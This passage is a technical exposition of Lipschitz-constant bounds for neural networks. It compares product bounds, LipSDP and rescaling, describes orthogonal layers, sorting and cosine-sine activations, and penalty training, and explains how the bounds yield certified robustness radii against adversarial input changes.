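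Felix Biertümpfel, Bin Hu and Peter Seiler proposed a method in October 2026 for bounding the Lipschitz constant over all inputs. It models two copies of the network, one for each of the two inputs being compared. Kuang and colleagues describe the method as an exponential-time algorithm built around a semidefinite program, meant to reduce some of the looseness caused by dead neurons, biases and scaling. Exponential run time limits such a method to small networks, unless it can stop early with a valid bound.

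### How the bounds are ordered

For activation functions with slopes between 0 and 1, the bounds always come in the same order:

true constant ≤ worst-bias constant ≤ LipSDP-Neuron ≤ best rescaled product ≤ product bound.

The first inequality follows from the definition of the worst-bias constant. The second holds because LipSDP-Neuron never uses the biases, so its bound must hold for the worst ones too. The last holds because one may set all scaling factors to 1.

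It remains to show that LipSDP-Neuron is at least as good as any rescaling. Take a rescaled network with matrices M₁, …, M_L and product of norms P. Rescaling a neuron multiplies both v and x by the same factor, so the slope inequality still holds. For every neuron,

v² − x² = 2x(v − x) + (v − x)².

Let h be the difference that enters a layer with matrix M. Adding up this identity over the layer's neurons gives

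‖M‖²‖h‖² − ‖x‖² = ( ‖M‖²‖h‖² − ‖v‖² ) + 2 Σ xᵢ(vᵢ − xᵢ) + Σ (vᵢ − xᵢ)².

The first bracket is nonnegative because v = Mh, and the last sum consists of squares. Multiplying each layer's equation by the squared norms of all later matrices and adding the equations cancels everything on the left except P² times the squared input difference and the last hidden layer's term, ‖M_L‖²‖x_(L−1)‖². The latter is at least the squared output difference. This gives a certificate of the kind LipSDP-Neuron searches for, with K = P. In the original network, the multiplier of neuron i is cᵢ² times the squared norms of all later rescaled matrices. LipSDP-Neuron can therefore always reach the best rescaled product, and it can go lower by using the squares (vᵢ − xᵢ)².

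Three small ReLU networks show where the gaps can occur. The second has two inputs, three hidden neurons and output weights that are all 1. Its input weight vectors, (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), point in evenly spaced directions.

| Network | True constant | Worst-bias | LipSDP-Neuron | Best rescaled | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4.47 |
| three evenly spaced directions | 1 | 1 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
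| 0.1·ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.1x) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.01 |

In the second network, rescaling does not lower the bound because all the neurons are equivalent. LipSDP-Neuron halves the bound, but the result is still 6% above the worst-bias constant. The method requires the quadratic form to be nonnegative even for combinations of differences that no slopes between 0 and 1 could produce.

With one input, one hidden layer and one output, this last loss never occurs. Each neuron has a product, its input weight times its output weight. Let P be the sum of the positive products and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The worst-bias constant is the larger of P and N, the best rescaled product is P + N, and the linear-network norm is |P − N|. The averaged bound of the rescaled network is (P + N + |P − N|)/2, which equals the larger of P and N. For one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron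 never exceeds this averaged bound, so it equals the worst-bias constant.

The third network has no negative weights. The linear-network norm is always a lower bound on the worst-bias constant, and when no weight is negative, rescaling can bring the product bound down to that norm or arbitrarily close to it. The worst-bias constant, the best rescaled product and every bound between them are then equal, and a semidefinite program can't improve on the factors from the Perron vectors.

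The semidefinite bound also gains nothing over rescaling if the slopes may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, as for the sine. The slope inequality is then v² − x² ≥ 0, without a product of v and x. The quadratic form therefore splits into a separate condition for each layer's vector. With Λ_L = I, the conditions are

K²‖x₀‖² ≥ x₀ᵀW₁ᵀΛ₁W₁x₀ and x_lᵀΛ_l x_l ≥ x_lᵀW_(l+1)ᵀΛ_(l+1)W_(l+1)x_l.

Suppose all multipliers are positive, and let C_l be the diagonal matrix of their square roots. The first condition becomes ‖C₁W₁‖ ≤ K, and the others become ‖C_(l+1)W_(l+1)C_l⁻¹‖ ≤ 1. The product of these rescaled norms is at most K, so rescaling achieves the same bound. A multiplier can be zero only if the neuron's outgoing weights have no effect in the next condition, and replacing it with a small enough positive number changes the bound by an arbitrarily small amount. For sin(3x) − sin(x), both methods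 therefore give 4, while the true constant is 3.51. Adding a bias of π inside the second sine turns the function into sin(3x) + sin(x), whose slope at x = 0 is 4, so 4 is the worst-bias constant.

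## Training networks whose bound is nearly attained

Ordinary training doesn't use the product bound, and the bound is usually loose afterwards. One way to tighten it is to build the network from layers that preserve the lengths of vectors. Another is to add the bound to the training loss, so that training reduces the gap between the bound and the network's true Lipschitz constant.

### Layers that preserve length

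An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix W with WᵀW = I. It rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so all its singular values are 1. A rectangular matrix with all singular values equal to 1 is called semi-orthogonal. It preserves the length of every vector if it has more rows than columns. If it has more columns than rows, it preserves length only for vectors in the span of its rows and sends vectors perpendicular to that span to zero.

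Suppose that every weight matrix is of this kind, that no layer is wider than the one before it, and that the Jacobian P of each activation layer is orthogonal too. Then W_l W_lᵀ = I for every layer, and in the product

JJᵀ = W_L P_(L−1) ⋯ P₁W₁W₁ᵀP₁ᵀ ⋯ P_(L−1)ᵀ W_Lᵀ

the factors cancel in pairs from the inside out. This leaves JJᵀ = I, so the Jacobian has norm 1 at every input and the network attains its product bound everywhere. The same holds if no layer is narrower than the one before, or if the widths first fall and then rise. If they first rise and then fall, length can disappear, as in the earlier two-neuron network σ(x) − σ(x).

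ReLU does not have an orthogonal Jacobian, because it sets some entries to zero. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, replace it with sorting. Their MaxMin activation sorts the neurons of a layer in pairs, larger value first, and FullSort sorts the whole layer. Sorting only reorders the entries, so at almost every input its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which is orthogonal. The absolute value also has an orthogonal Jacobian at almost every input, because its slopes are 1 and −1. Anil and colleagues show that on bounded inputs it can represent the same functions as MaxMin when all spectral norms are at most 1.

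The function |x| is a simple test case. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin sorts this pair into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the output weights (1, −1)/√2 map that to |x|. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which is exactly the Lipschitz constant of |x|.

To compare activation functions on larger problems, Anil and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. This is the largest difference between a function's average outputs on the two distributions, among all functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1. They chose distributions for which the distance is 1 and the best function is a cone with slope 1 everywhere. Networks with a product bound of 1 reached the following values:

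| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

FullSort does best here, but Anil and colleagues found it often harder to train than MaxMin.

The choice of matrices also matters. In a second experiment, the networks were again trained to maximize a difference in average output, this time between real handwritten digits and generated ones. ReLU networks reached 0.95 with matrices that were only divided by their spectral norm and 1.40 with semi-orthogonal matrices. For MaxMin networks, the values were 1.36 and 2.16. All four networks had a product bound of 1, so the higher values show that the network used more of the slope the bound allowed.

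### Why a steep ReLU network must be linear

Anil and colleagues' Theorem 1 explains why ReLU does badly on the cones. The theorem covers networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and activation functions that act on each neuron separately, never decrease, and have slopes of at most 1. If such a network's gradient has length 1 at almost every input, the network is a linear function plus a constant.

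The proof starts at the output. The gradient is w·D·J, where w is the row of output weights, D holds the slopes of the last hidden layer, and J is the Jacobian of everything before it. None of the three factors can lengthen a vector, so a gradient of length 1 requires that wD also have length 1. Since w itself has length at most 1,

Σ (1 − dᵢ²)·wᵢ² = 0,

and every neuron with wᵢ ≠ 0 must have slope dᵢ = 1. An increasing function can't have slope −1, so these neurons have slope exactly 1 at almost every input. They merely add a constant to what they receive. One can therefore merge the last two weight matrices into one and repeat the argument with the layer before, until only a single linear map is left.

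A ReLU network can attain its product bound without contradicting the theorem, which concerns functions that are equally steep everywhere. Attaining the bound requires steepness in only one place. ReLU(x), for example, attains its bound of 1 although its slope is 0 for all negative x. If a network has to be both nonlinear and steep in many places, however, its product bound must exceed its true Lipschitz constant.

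A ReLU network with one hidden layer that computes |x| has a tightness ratio of at most 1/2. At x = 0 the slope jumps from −1 to 1. A hidden neuron with input weight wᵢ and output weight aᵢ that switches there contributes aᵢ|wᵢ| to the jump, so these contributions add up to 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two weight matrices' spectral norms is at least 2, while the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) attains the ratio 1/2.

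Anil and colleagues credit Huster and colleagues (2018) with the first proof that norm-constrained ReLU networks cannot represent the absolute value. That proof measures each matrix by its largest row sum. For spectral norms, the limit of 2 holds only with one hidden layer. With p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), a second hidden layer gives

|x| = ¼·ReLU(2p − q) + ½·ReLU(p + 2q).

The three norms are √2, √5 and √5/4, and their product is 1.77. Adding layers can bring the bound close to √2 ≈ 1.41, but not below it if the formula is to hold for all x. When x is large and positive, only first-layer neurons with positive weights respond to a change in x, and when x is large and negative, only those with negative weights do. So each group must produce a slope of 1 on its own, and the squared norm of the first matrix is the sum of the squared lengths of the two groups' weight vectors.

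A ReLU network can avoid the problem with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The layer x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, so it never increases the distance between two inputs. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb prove in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) that networks made of such layers can approximate every function with one output and Lipschitz constant at most 1 on a bounded region. However, the constant of such a layer is not a product of spectral norms, and adding the constants of its two terms would give 1 + 2 = 3.

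ReLU networks come much closer to their bound on classification, where the network does not have to be steep everywhere. Anil and colleagues trained networks with orthonormal weights and a product bound of 10 on MNIST. The ReLU network's largest Jacobian norm over the training data was closer to 8 than to 10, so its tightness ratio is roughly 0.8 or more. The sorting network's largest norm was closer to 10. The constraint makes the bound tight partly by making the network more linear. Up to about 10% of the neurons in a constrained ReLU network were on for every training image, so they acted as linear neurons. Without the constraint, hardly any neuron was on for more than 40% of the images.

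### What MaxMin cannot represent

Anil and colleagues proved that sorting networks can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant at most 1, but only when most of the weight matrices have largest row sum 1. They left open whether the same is true for spectral norms. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, found a function of one variable that MaxMin networks with spectral norms of at most 1 cannot represent exactly. It has slope 1 up to x = −1/2, slope −1 from there to x = 1/2, and slope 1 after that, so its graph is shaped like the letter N.

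MaxMin is equivalent to rotating each pair of neurons by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate, and rotating back. Suppose a network of absolute values computes the N-shaped function, and consider the first neuron that folds its input, at a point x₀. If this neuron's input is θ(x − x₀), its output is the same for x₀ + s and x₀ − s. The representations of these two points are then at most √(1 − θ²)·2s apart, and later layers can't increase that distance. But for large s, the values of the N-shaped function at the two points differ by 2s − 2, which exceeds √(1 − θ²)·2s when s is large enough, a contradiction.

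The proof uses inputs arbitrarily far from zero, so it doesn't rule out good approximations on a bounded interval. But when Prach and Lampert trained networks with three layers of 40 neurons on the interval from −3 to 3, the fitted curves for MaxMin and the absolute value were still visibly wrong after 1,000 epochs.

Their remedy is to use the N shape itself as the activation function and to learn the positions of its two corners. All its slopes are 1 or −1, so it preserves length, and networks that use it with one input and one output can represent every continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces with slopes between −1 and 1. Prach and Lampert compared the two activations on three image classification datasets, with three kinds of layers each. They measured the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a guarantee that small changes to the image won't alter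 the result. The N-activation was better in seven of the nine cases, but every difference was less than one percentage point. They conclude that the missing functions may not matter much in practice.

### Ways to build the matrices

An optimiser that changes the weights freely will not keep them orthogonal. Most methods therefore let it change an unconstrained matrix θ and compute the weights from θ by a formula. The table lists the main methods for dense layers from the survey by Brau and colleagues. In two of them, A stands for θ − θᵀ.

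| Method | Weights or layer | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| spectral normalisation | θ / ‖θ‖ | largest is 1 |
| AOL (almost-orthogonal layers) | column i of θ divided by the square root of the i-th row sum of \|θᵀθ\| | none above 1 |
| Björck iteration | repeat W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), starting from θ | all approach 1 |
| Cayley transform | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | all equal 1 |
| exponential | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | all equal 1 |
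| CPL (convex potential layer) | h − 2θᵀReLU(θh + b)/‖θ‖² | layer never stretches a distance |

Only the Björck, Cayley and exponential methods aim to preserve length. Spectral normalisation sets just the largest singular value to 1. The other singular values could also be 1, but Anil and colleagues found that they rarely are in practice.

The Björck iteration replaces each singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.22 after two rounds, 0.66 after five and 0.998 after eight. Values that start between 0 and 1 never rise above 1, so stopping early still keeps the spectral norm at most 1, but the matrix shortens some vectors. Anil and colleagues used two or three rounds per training step and at least 15 at the end.

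The Cayley transform and the exponential produce exactly orthogonal square matrices. If A has rows (0, −t) and (t, 0), the exponential is a rotation by t radians, and the Cayley transform is a rotation by 2·arctan(t) radians in the opposite direction. As Luo and colleagues note, the Cayley transform can't produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, which excludes all reflections.

For dense layers, a program can store the finished weights after training, so the network runs as fast as an ordinary one. This is harder for convolutions. A common method applies one of the formulas separately at each frequency, but the resulting kernels are as large as the image, so the network must compute Fourier transforms whenever it runs. The convolutional version of the exponential, called SOC, must sum its series again for each input.

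Some alternatives don't use a formula. Parseval networks, from 2017, are trained with a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² in the loss, which pulls the weights towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. With the right step size, a gradient step on this penalty is one round of the Björck iteration, but Anil and colleagues note that people usually use a far smaller step size. LipNeXt, from 2026, instead changes the optimiser so that the weight matrices stay orthogonal after every step. Brau and colleagues know of no such optimiser for convolution kernels, and LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts of the image between multiplications by orthogonal matrices.

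### Putting the bound into the loss

The second approach leaves the weights unconstrained but penalizes a large product bound. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an extra class to a classifier. The score of this class is the second-highest original score plus the most that the gap between the top two scores could shrink, according to the product bound, when the input changes by a given distance. Training always treats the extra class as wrong, so the network can avoid predicting it only by separating its scores more widely or by lowering the bound.

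After training, Leino and colleagues searched for steep places by optimisation and compared the result with the product bound:

| Data | Product bound | Lower bound found | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 15.8 | 11.0 | 0.70 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.47 |

These ratios are far above those of ordinary deep networks. The product bounds of the normally trained comparison networks were several orders of magnitude larger. Some of the improvement may be due to the activation function, since Leino and colleagues used sorting in pairs for their networks and ReLU for the others. Near a typical test image, however, the steepest slope that they found was only 6% to 35% of the bound.

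Kuang and colleagues offer an explanation of why such pressure can tighten the bound without changing what the network computes. Their Theorem 2.5 covers the simplest case, in which a network with square weight matrices and no activation functions must compute the identity, W_L ⋯ W₁ = I. Let K be the product of the matrices' spectral norms. K is at least 1 because the norm of I is 1. By the theorem, K = 1 exactly when every matrix has condition number 1, meaning that its singular values are all equal.

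For the proof, note that the factors can be moved around in a circle without changing the product, so

W_i⁻¹ = W_(i−1) ⋯ W₁W_L ⋯ W_(i+1).

The norm of W_i⁻¹ is therefore at most the product of the norms of all the other matrices. Multiplying by ‖W_i‖ gives

‖W_i‖ · ‖W_i⁻¹‖ ≤ K.

The left side is the condition number of W_i. If K = 1, every condition number must be 1. Conversely, if every condition number is 1, each W_i is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, so the norm of the product equals the product of the norms and K = 1.

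For example, diag(2, 1) followed by diag(1/2, 1) computes the identity, but the bound K is 2. We can gradually change both matrices to I while the network continues to compute the identity, which lowers K to 1. The true Lipschitz constant is 1 throughout, so the bound becomes exact.

Kuang and colleagues conclude that penalising the product bound makes it tight in a network with more weights than it needs. For networks with activation functions, this is a conjecture supported by experiments. It can't hold for every activation function, because a network with one hidden ReLU layer that computes |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, has a product bound of at least 2, no matter how many neurons it has or how strong the penalty is.

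### Cosines and sines

This limit is a reason to choose the activation function together with the penalty. Kuang and colleagues give each neuron two outputs, cos(x) and sin(x). The squares of their slopes, −sin(x) and cos(x), add to 1, so a small change in x produces a change of the same length in the pair. The Jacobian of the activation layer therefore preserves every length at every input, and no neuron can be dead.

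A layer of this kind computes A·cos(y) + B·sin(y), and its contribution to the product bound is the norm of the combined matrix (A B). Biases inside the activation are unnecessary, because

w·sin(y + b) = (w·sin b)·cos(y) + (w·cos b)·sin(y).

The earlier example sin(x) + sin(x + b) shows what this can achieve. As an ordinary sine network it has a product bound of 2 for every b, although its true constant is 2·|cos(b/2)|. In the new form it is

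sin(b)·cos(x) + (1 + cos b)·sin(x),

and the length of the two output weights is √(2 + 2cos b) = 2·|cos(b/2)|. The bound now equals the true constant for every b, including b = π, where both are zero.

However, the improvement comes from merging the two neurons, which was possible only because their input weights were equal. If one converts a sine network neuron by neuron, the bound does not change. With aᵢ as the output weights of neuron i, the matrix (A B) satisfies

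AAᵀ + BBᵀ = Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ(sin²bᵢ + cos²bᵢ) = Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ,

which is the same as for the original output matrix. With a single input and generic input weights, there is little to gain anyway, because the biases then do not affect the true constant.

The full layer also has a positive scale λ for each neuron and uses λ·cos(y/λ) and λ·sin(y/λ). The scale changes how quickly the neuron oscillates but not its slope, so it does not appear in the bound. Training the scales together with the weights has the same effect as searching for a good diagonal rescaling.

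Kuang and colleagues bring the bound K to a target L* by minimising the loss plus μK. Every 200 steps they multiply μ by K/L*, so μ grows when K is above the target and shrinks when K is below it.

### Results on handwritten digits

Kuang and colleagues trained small digit classifiers on MNIST with hidden layers of 100 neurons, using ten targets between 10 and 100. For comparison, they applied the same penalty to a ReLU network and trained networks with four kinds of ReLU layers that satisfy the target by construction. The table includes two of these, CPL and Sandwich. Sandwich allows exactly the weights that a semidefinite bound can certify. The table's values are training losses averaged over recent steps.

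| Target | Sandwich | CPL | ReLU with penalty | Cosine-sine with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4·10⁻⁴ | 3.1·10⁻⁴ | 3.3·10⁻³ | 5.5·10⁻⁴ |
| 16.7 | 4.2·10⁻⁵ | 3.2·10⁻⁵ | 3.2·10⁻⁴ | 3.7·10⁻⁵ |
| 35.9 | 1.9·10⁻⁶ | 4.6·10⁻⁶ | 4.7·10⁻⁶ | 4.1·10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 2.1·10⁻⁸ | 2.9·10⁻⁷ | 1.5·10⁻⁸ | 8.4·10⁻⁹ |

The cosine-sine network had the lowest loss at seven of the ten targets, and CPL at the three smallest. More surprisingly, although the penalised ReLU network's bound is a plain product of norms, it had a slightly lower loss than Sandwich at the three largest targets. At the target of 10, the ReLU network's loss was about 7 times higher than Sandwich's and 6 times higher than the cosine-sine network's, so the activation function matters most when the constraint is strict.

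These losses measure how closely a network can fit its training data under a given bound, which is the problem Kuang and colleagues set out to solve. They are weak evidence of how well it classifies new images. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target, and even a loss of 5·10⁻⁴ corresponds to a probability of about 99.95% for the correct digit. The experiment includes no lower bounds on the true constants, so it doesn't measure the tightness ratio, and a low loss is at most indirect evidence of a tight bound.

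The comparison has other limitations. It leaves out MaxMin and FullSort because they took too long to train. The cosine-sine network has about 12% more weights than the ReLU network, since each hidden neuron has two outputs. The averages for the two penalised networks include only the steps at which the bound was within the target. One network finished training with a bound 0.23% above its target of 77.4.

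A second experiment used autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. Kuang and colleagues required a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If realistic images form a curved surface, a perfect autoencoder leaves every point of the surface where it is, so its constant can't be less than 1. The standard of comparison is principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method, whose constant is exactly 1. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel in thousandths:

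| Width of the narrow layer | PCA | MaxMin | ReLU with penalty | Cosine-sine with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.87 | 37.87 | 37.87 | 33.37 |
| 32 | 17.24 | 17.24 | 19.09 | 13.28 |
| 128 | 4.29 | 4.27 | 6.02 | 3.38 |

The cosine-sine network's error was 12% to 24% lower than PCA's at the five widths tested, and the results on test images were nearly the same. None of the other networks improved noticeably on PCA. For ReLU this fits the linearity theorem, since a network that must preserve lengths and can do so only where it is linear will end up close to the best linear method. But MaxMin didn't do better, so the ability to preserve lengths doesn't fully explain the difference.

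Each network in this experiment learns its own distance measure, given by a matrix U, and its Lipschitz constant is guaranteed to be at most 1 only in that measure. In ordinary pixel distance, this bound must be multiplied by the condition number of U, which Kuang and colleagues do not limit, so the constraint is weaker than it looks. PCA, by contrast, satisfies the constraint in pixel distance. Each result comes from a single random initialisation.

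A search over pairs of images gives lower bounds on the autoencoders' Lipschitz constants. Divided by the product bound, these range from 0.53 to 0.77 for the cosine-sine networks and from 0.25 to 0.52 for the penalised ReLU networks. The search probably fell well short of the true constants. It found values between 0.19 and 0.53 for the MaxMin networks, but these networks first narrow and then widen, so with fully orthogonalised weights their true constant is exactly 1. The ratio for the cosine-sine networks is still guaranteed to be at least 0.53, but the low values for the other networks are weak evidence that their bounds are loose.

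### Alignment that comes from training itself

In linear networks, gradient descent can align the layers without any penalty. Suppose that the loss depends only on the product W_L ⋯ W₁, and let G be its gradient with respect to that product. By the chain rule, the gradient for a single layer is

∇_l = (W_L ⋯ W_(l+1))ᵀ G (W_(l−1) ⋯ W₁)ᵀ.

It follows that W_(l+1)ᵀ∇_(l+1) = ∇_l W_lᵀ. If the steps are very small, W_(l+1)ᵀW_(l+1) and W_l W_lᵀ therefore change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant throughout training.

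If the initial weights are small, the difference between W_(l+1)ᵀW_(l+1) and W_l W_lᵀ is also small, so the two matrices are nearly equal once the weights have grown. The eigenvectors of the first matrix are the input directions of layer l + 1, and those of the second are the output directions of layer l. Neighbouring layers are therefore aligned, and the product bound is nearly exact. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, makes the difference decay exponentially, so with enough training the initial weights need not be small.

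Ji and Telgarsky proved a stronger result in *Gradient Descent Aligns the Layers of Deep Linear Networks* (2019). For a linear network that separates two classes, each weight matrix, divided by its norm, approaches a matrix with only one nonzero singular value, and the directions of neighbouring layers align.

With ReLU between the layers, only the diagonal entries of the difference remain constant. This means that for every hidden neuron, the squared length of its incoming weights and bias minus the squared length of its outgoing weights doesn't change. If the initial weights are small, each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights therefore end up about equally long. Equal lengths are the best rescaling in a network with one input, one hidden layer, one output and no biases. However, they don't align the signs, and in deeper networks they don't align the layers either.

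Measurements on large networks suggest that these effects are too weak to keep the bound tight. In Khromov and Singh's experiments with ResNet50, the gap between the product bound and the largest Jacobian norm grew enormously during training.

### Transformers

The product bound does not apply directly to transformers, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces each token by a weighted average of all tokens, and the weights depend on products of the tokens themselves. Take two tokens, the numbers a and b, and let the layer use a·a and a·b as scores for the first token. Its new value is then

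(e^(a·a)·a + e^(a·b)·b) / (e^(a·a) + e^(a·b)).

At a = 0, the derivative with respect to a is 1/2 + b²/4, which is 25.5 for b = 10 and grows without limit as b grows. Layer normalisation divides each token by the standard deviation of its entries, so its slope also grows without limit as the standard deviation goes to zero.

A finite constant requires changing the layers or limiting their inputs. Brau and colleagues describe versions of attention that compute scores from squared distances instead of products. These have a finite constant, but the known bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer, a vision transformer from 2023, replaces each component. It computes attention scores from the angle between tokens, uses mean subtraction alone instead of layer normalisation, and gives its skip connections adjustable weights. According to Brau and colleagues, such designs have so far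 helped more with stable training than with guarantees, and no transformer has certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

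## From the bound to a robustness certificate

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Attack programs search for such changes, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can prove that no change below a certain size alters the prediction. With the bound known, this size can be computed for any input by running the network once on that input.

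### The certified radius

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let y be the predicted class at an input x, and let the margin M be the highest score minus the second highest. Let L be an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. If the input changes by δ, the vector of scores changes by a vector Δ of length at most L‖δ‖.

The lead of class y over another class j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. This is the inner product of Δ with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

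|Δ_y − Δ_j| ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

The lead is at least M to begin with, so the prediction cannot change as long as √2 · L · ‖δ‖ is below M. The certified radius is therefore

r = M / (√2 · L).

The factor √2 comes from the worst case, in which a score change of length 1 lowers one score by about 0.71 and raises the other by the same amount, closing a gap of about 1.41. Bounding the two scores separately would give a factor of 2. Brau and colleagues state the result for other ways of measuring length. The factor is 2 if the length of both inputs and scores is measured by the largest absolute entry, and 1 if it is measured by the sum of the absolute entries.

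For the digit classifier whose product bound is 26.78, suppose that an image has a margin of 3. The three bounds computed for this network give the following radii:

| Method | Bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| product bound | 26.78 | 0.079 |
| best rescaling found | 21.94 | 0.097 |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 0.119 |

These radii are in the units of the network's input. Many programs divide the pixel values of handwritten digits by about 0.31 before the first layer, and multiplying the radius by the same number then gives the distance between the original images.

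All three radii are small compared with 1.58, a radius at which researchers often test digit classifiers. To certify that radius, this network would need a margin of 60 with the product bound and 40 with ECLipsE. Leino and colleagues trained their digit classifier to have a small product bound. Its bound is 2.3, so it would need a margin of only 5.1.

The radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to the bound. Multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies both by 10, so it doesn't change the radius. Temperature scaling is a common method that divides a trained network's scores by a constant so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) points out that this therefore can't make a network more robust.

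A certified radius guarantees that the prediction is stable, even if it is wrong. The usual measure of performance is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least ε. In 2018, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama trained networks to increase certified accuracy, using a loss that rewards a margin above √2 · L · ε. Leino and colleagues introduced an extra class for the same purpose in 2021.

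### Where the certificate falls short

Let R be the true distance from x to the nearest input with a different prediction. Over this distance the margin falls from M to 0, so its average rate of decrease is M/R. The certified radius is the distance at which the margin would reach 0 if it fell at the rate √2 · P all the way, where P is the computed product bound. The certificate therefore recovers the fraction

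r / R = (M / R) / (√2 · P)

of the true distance. Several separate losses make this fraction small. For each one, the table gives a ratio that equals 1 if there is no loss:

| Source of loss | Ratio to compute |
|---|---|
| inexact layer norms | product of the exact norms ÷ product of the computed norms |
| multiplying the norms | semidefinite bound ÷ product of the exact norms |
| biases that rule out steep activation patterns | largest Jacobian norm found anywhere ÷ semidefinite bound |
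| one constant for all inputs | largest Jacobian norm found near x ÷ largest found anywhere |
| √2 for every pair of classes | bound for the score difference f_y − f_j ÷ (√2 · bound for f) |
| a steepest direction that does not change the margin | at the steepest input near x, gradient length of f_y − f_j ÷ (√2 · Jacobian norm) |

For the digit classifier, the second ratio is 17.88/26.78 = 0.67. The third ratio also includes any slack in the semidefinite bound and anything the search missed. The last two ratios overlap because both compare the change in a score difference with the change in the whole score vector, so one shouldn't multiply them. Even if all the ratios are 1, the margin may fall faster in some places than in others, and the certificate assumes the fastest rate everywhere.

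R is usually unknown, but a successful attack gives an upper limit. If an attack changes the prediction at distance A, then R lies between the certified radius r and A, so r is at least a fraction r/A of R.

### Exact bounds that give poor certificates

A network can attain its product bound and still have certified radii far below the true distances. One reason is that it may be steep only far from the data. Consider a classifier with a single score g, whose sign decides between two classes:

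g(x) = ReLU(x + 5) + 3·ReLU(3x − 30) − 5.

For a single score, the certified radius is |g(x)|/L, without the √2. The input weights and the output weights are both (1, 3), so the product bound is √10 · √10 = 10. The network's slope equals this bound for x above 10, where both neurons are on. But if all the data lie between −5 and 5, the second neuron is off throughout that range and g(x) = x. At x = 1, the certified radius is 1/10, although the nearest input with a different prediction is 1 away.

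The steepest direction can also be harmless. Take the linear classifier with the two scores

f₁ = 5x₁ + x₂ and f₂ = 5x₁ − x₂.

A linear network with scores 5x₁ + x₂ and 5x₁ − x₂ has a weight matrix of spectral norm √50 ≈ 7.07, and it attains this Lipschitz bound at every input. The scores change fastest along x₁, but changing x₁ shifts both scores equally and so never changes the prediction. At the input (0, 1) the scores are 1 and −1, so the margin is 2 and the certified radius is 2/(√2 · √50) = 0.2. The true distance to the decision boundary, the line x₂ = 0, is 1.

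### A constant for each pair of classes

The second example needs only a different constant. The score difference f₁ − f₂ is 2x₂, whose Lipschitz constant is 2, and dividing the margin by 2 gives the true distance. In general, let L_yj be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of f_y − f_j. The certified radius is then

r = min over j ≠ y of ( f_y(x) − f_j(x) ) / L_yj.

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) uses this form for training. The class with the second-highest score does not always limit the radius, because the gap between the top score and a lower one may be able to shrink faster as the input changes.

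Bounding each pair of classes separately takes little extra computation. If w_y and w_j are the rows of the last weight matrix for the two classes, one can replace the norm of that matrix in the product bound with ‖w_y − w_j‖. This length is at most √2 times the norm of the matrix, so the certified radius can't get smaller. The length reaches that limit if all rows of the matrix are perpendicular to each other and equally long, so separate bounds don't increase the radius in a network whose last layer has orthonormal rows.

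### Bounds around a single input

The first example needs a local bound, which covers only the inputs within some distance s of x. If L_s is such a bound, the certified radius is the smaller of s and M/(√2 · L_s), or, for a single score, the smaller of s and |g(x)|/L_s. For g at x = 1, choosing s = 1 gives a local constant of 1 and a radius of 1, which is the true distance. A larger s raises the limit on the radius but may also increase L_s, because the larger region can include inputs where the function is steeper.

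Local bounds could give much larger radii in trained networks. The steepest slope that Leino and colleagues found near a typical test image was only 6% to 35% of the product bound. If the slopes stayed that low all the way to the decision boundary, local bounds could make the radii roughly 3 to 16 times larger. But they may not, since Khromov and Singh found that a network was steepest near the boundary between classes.

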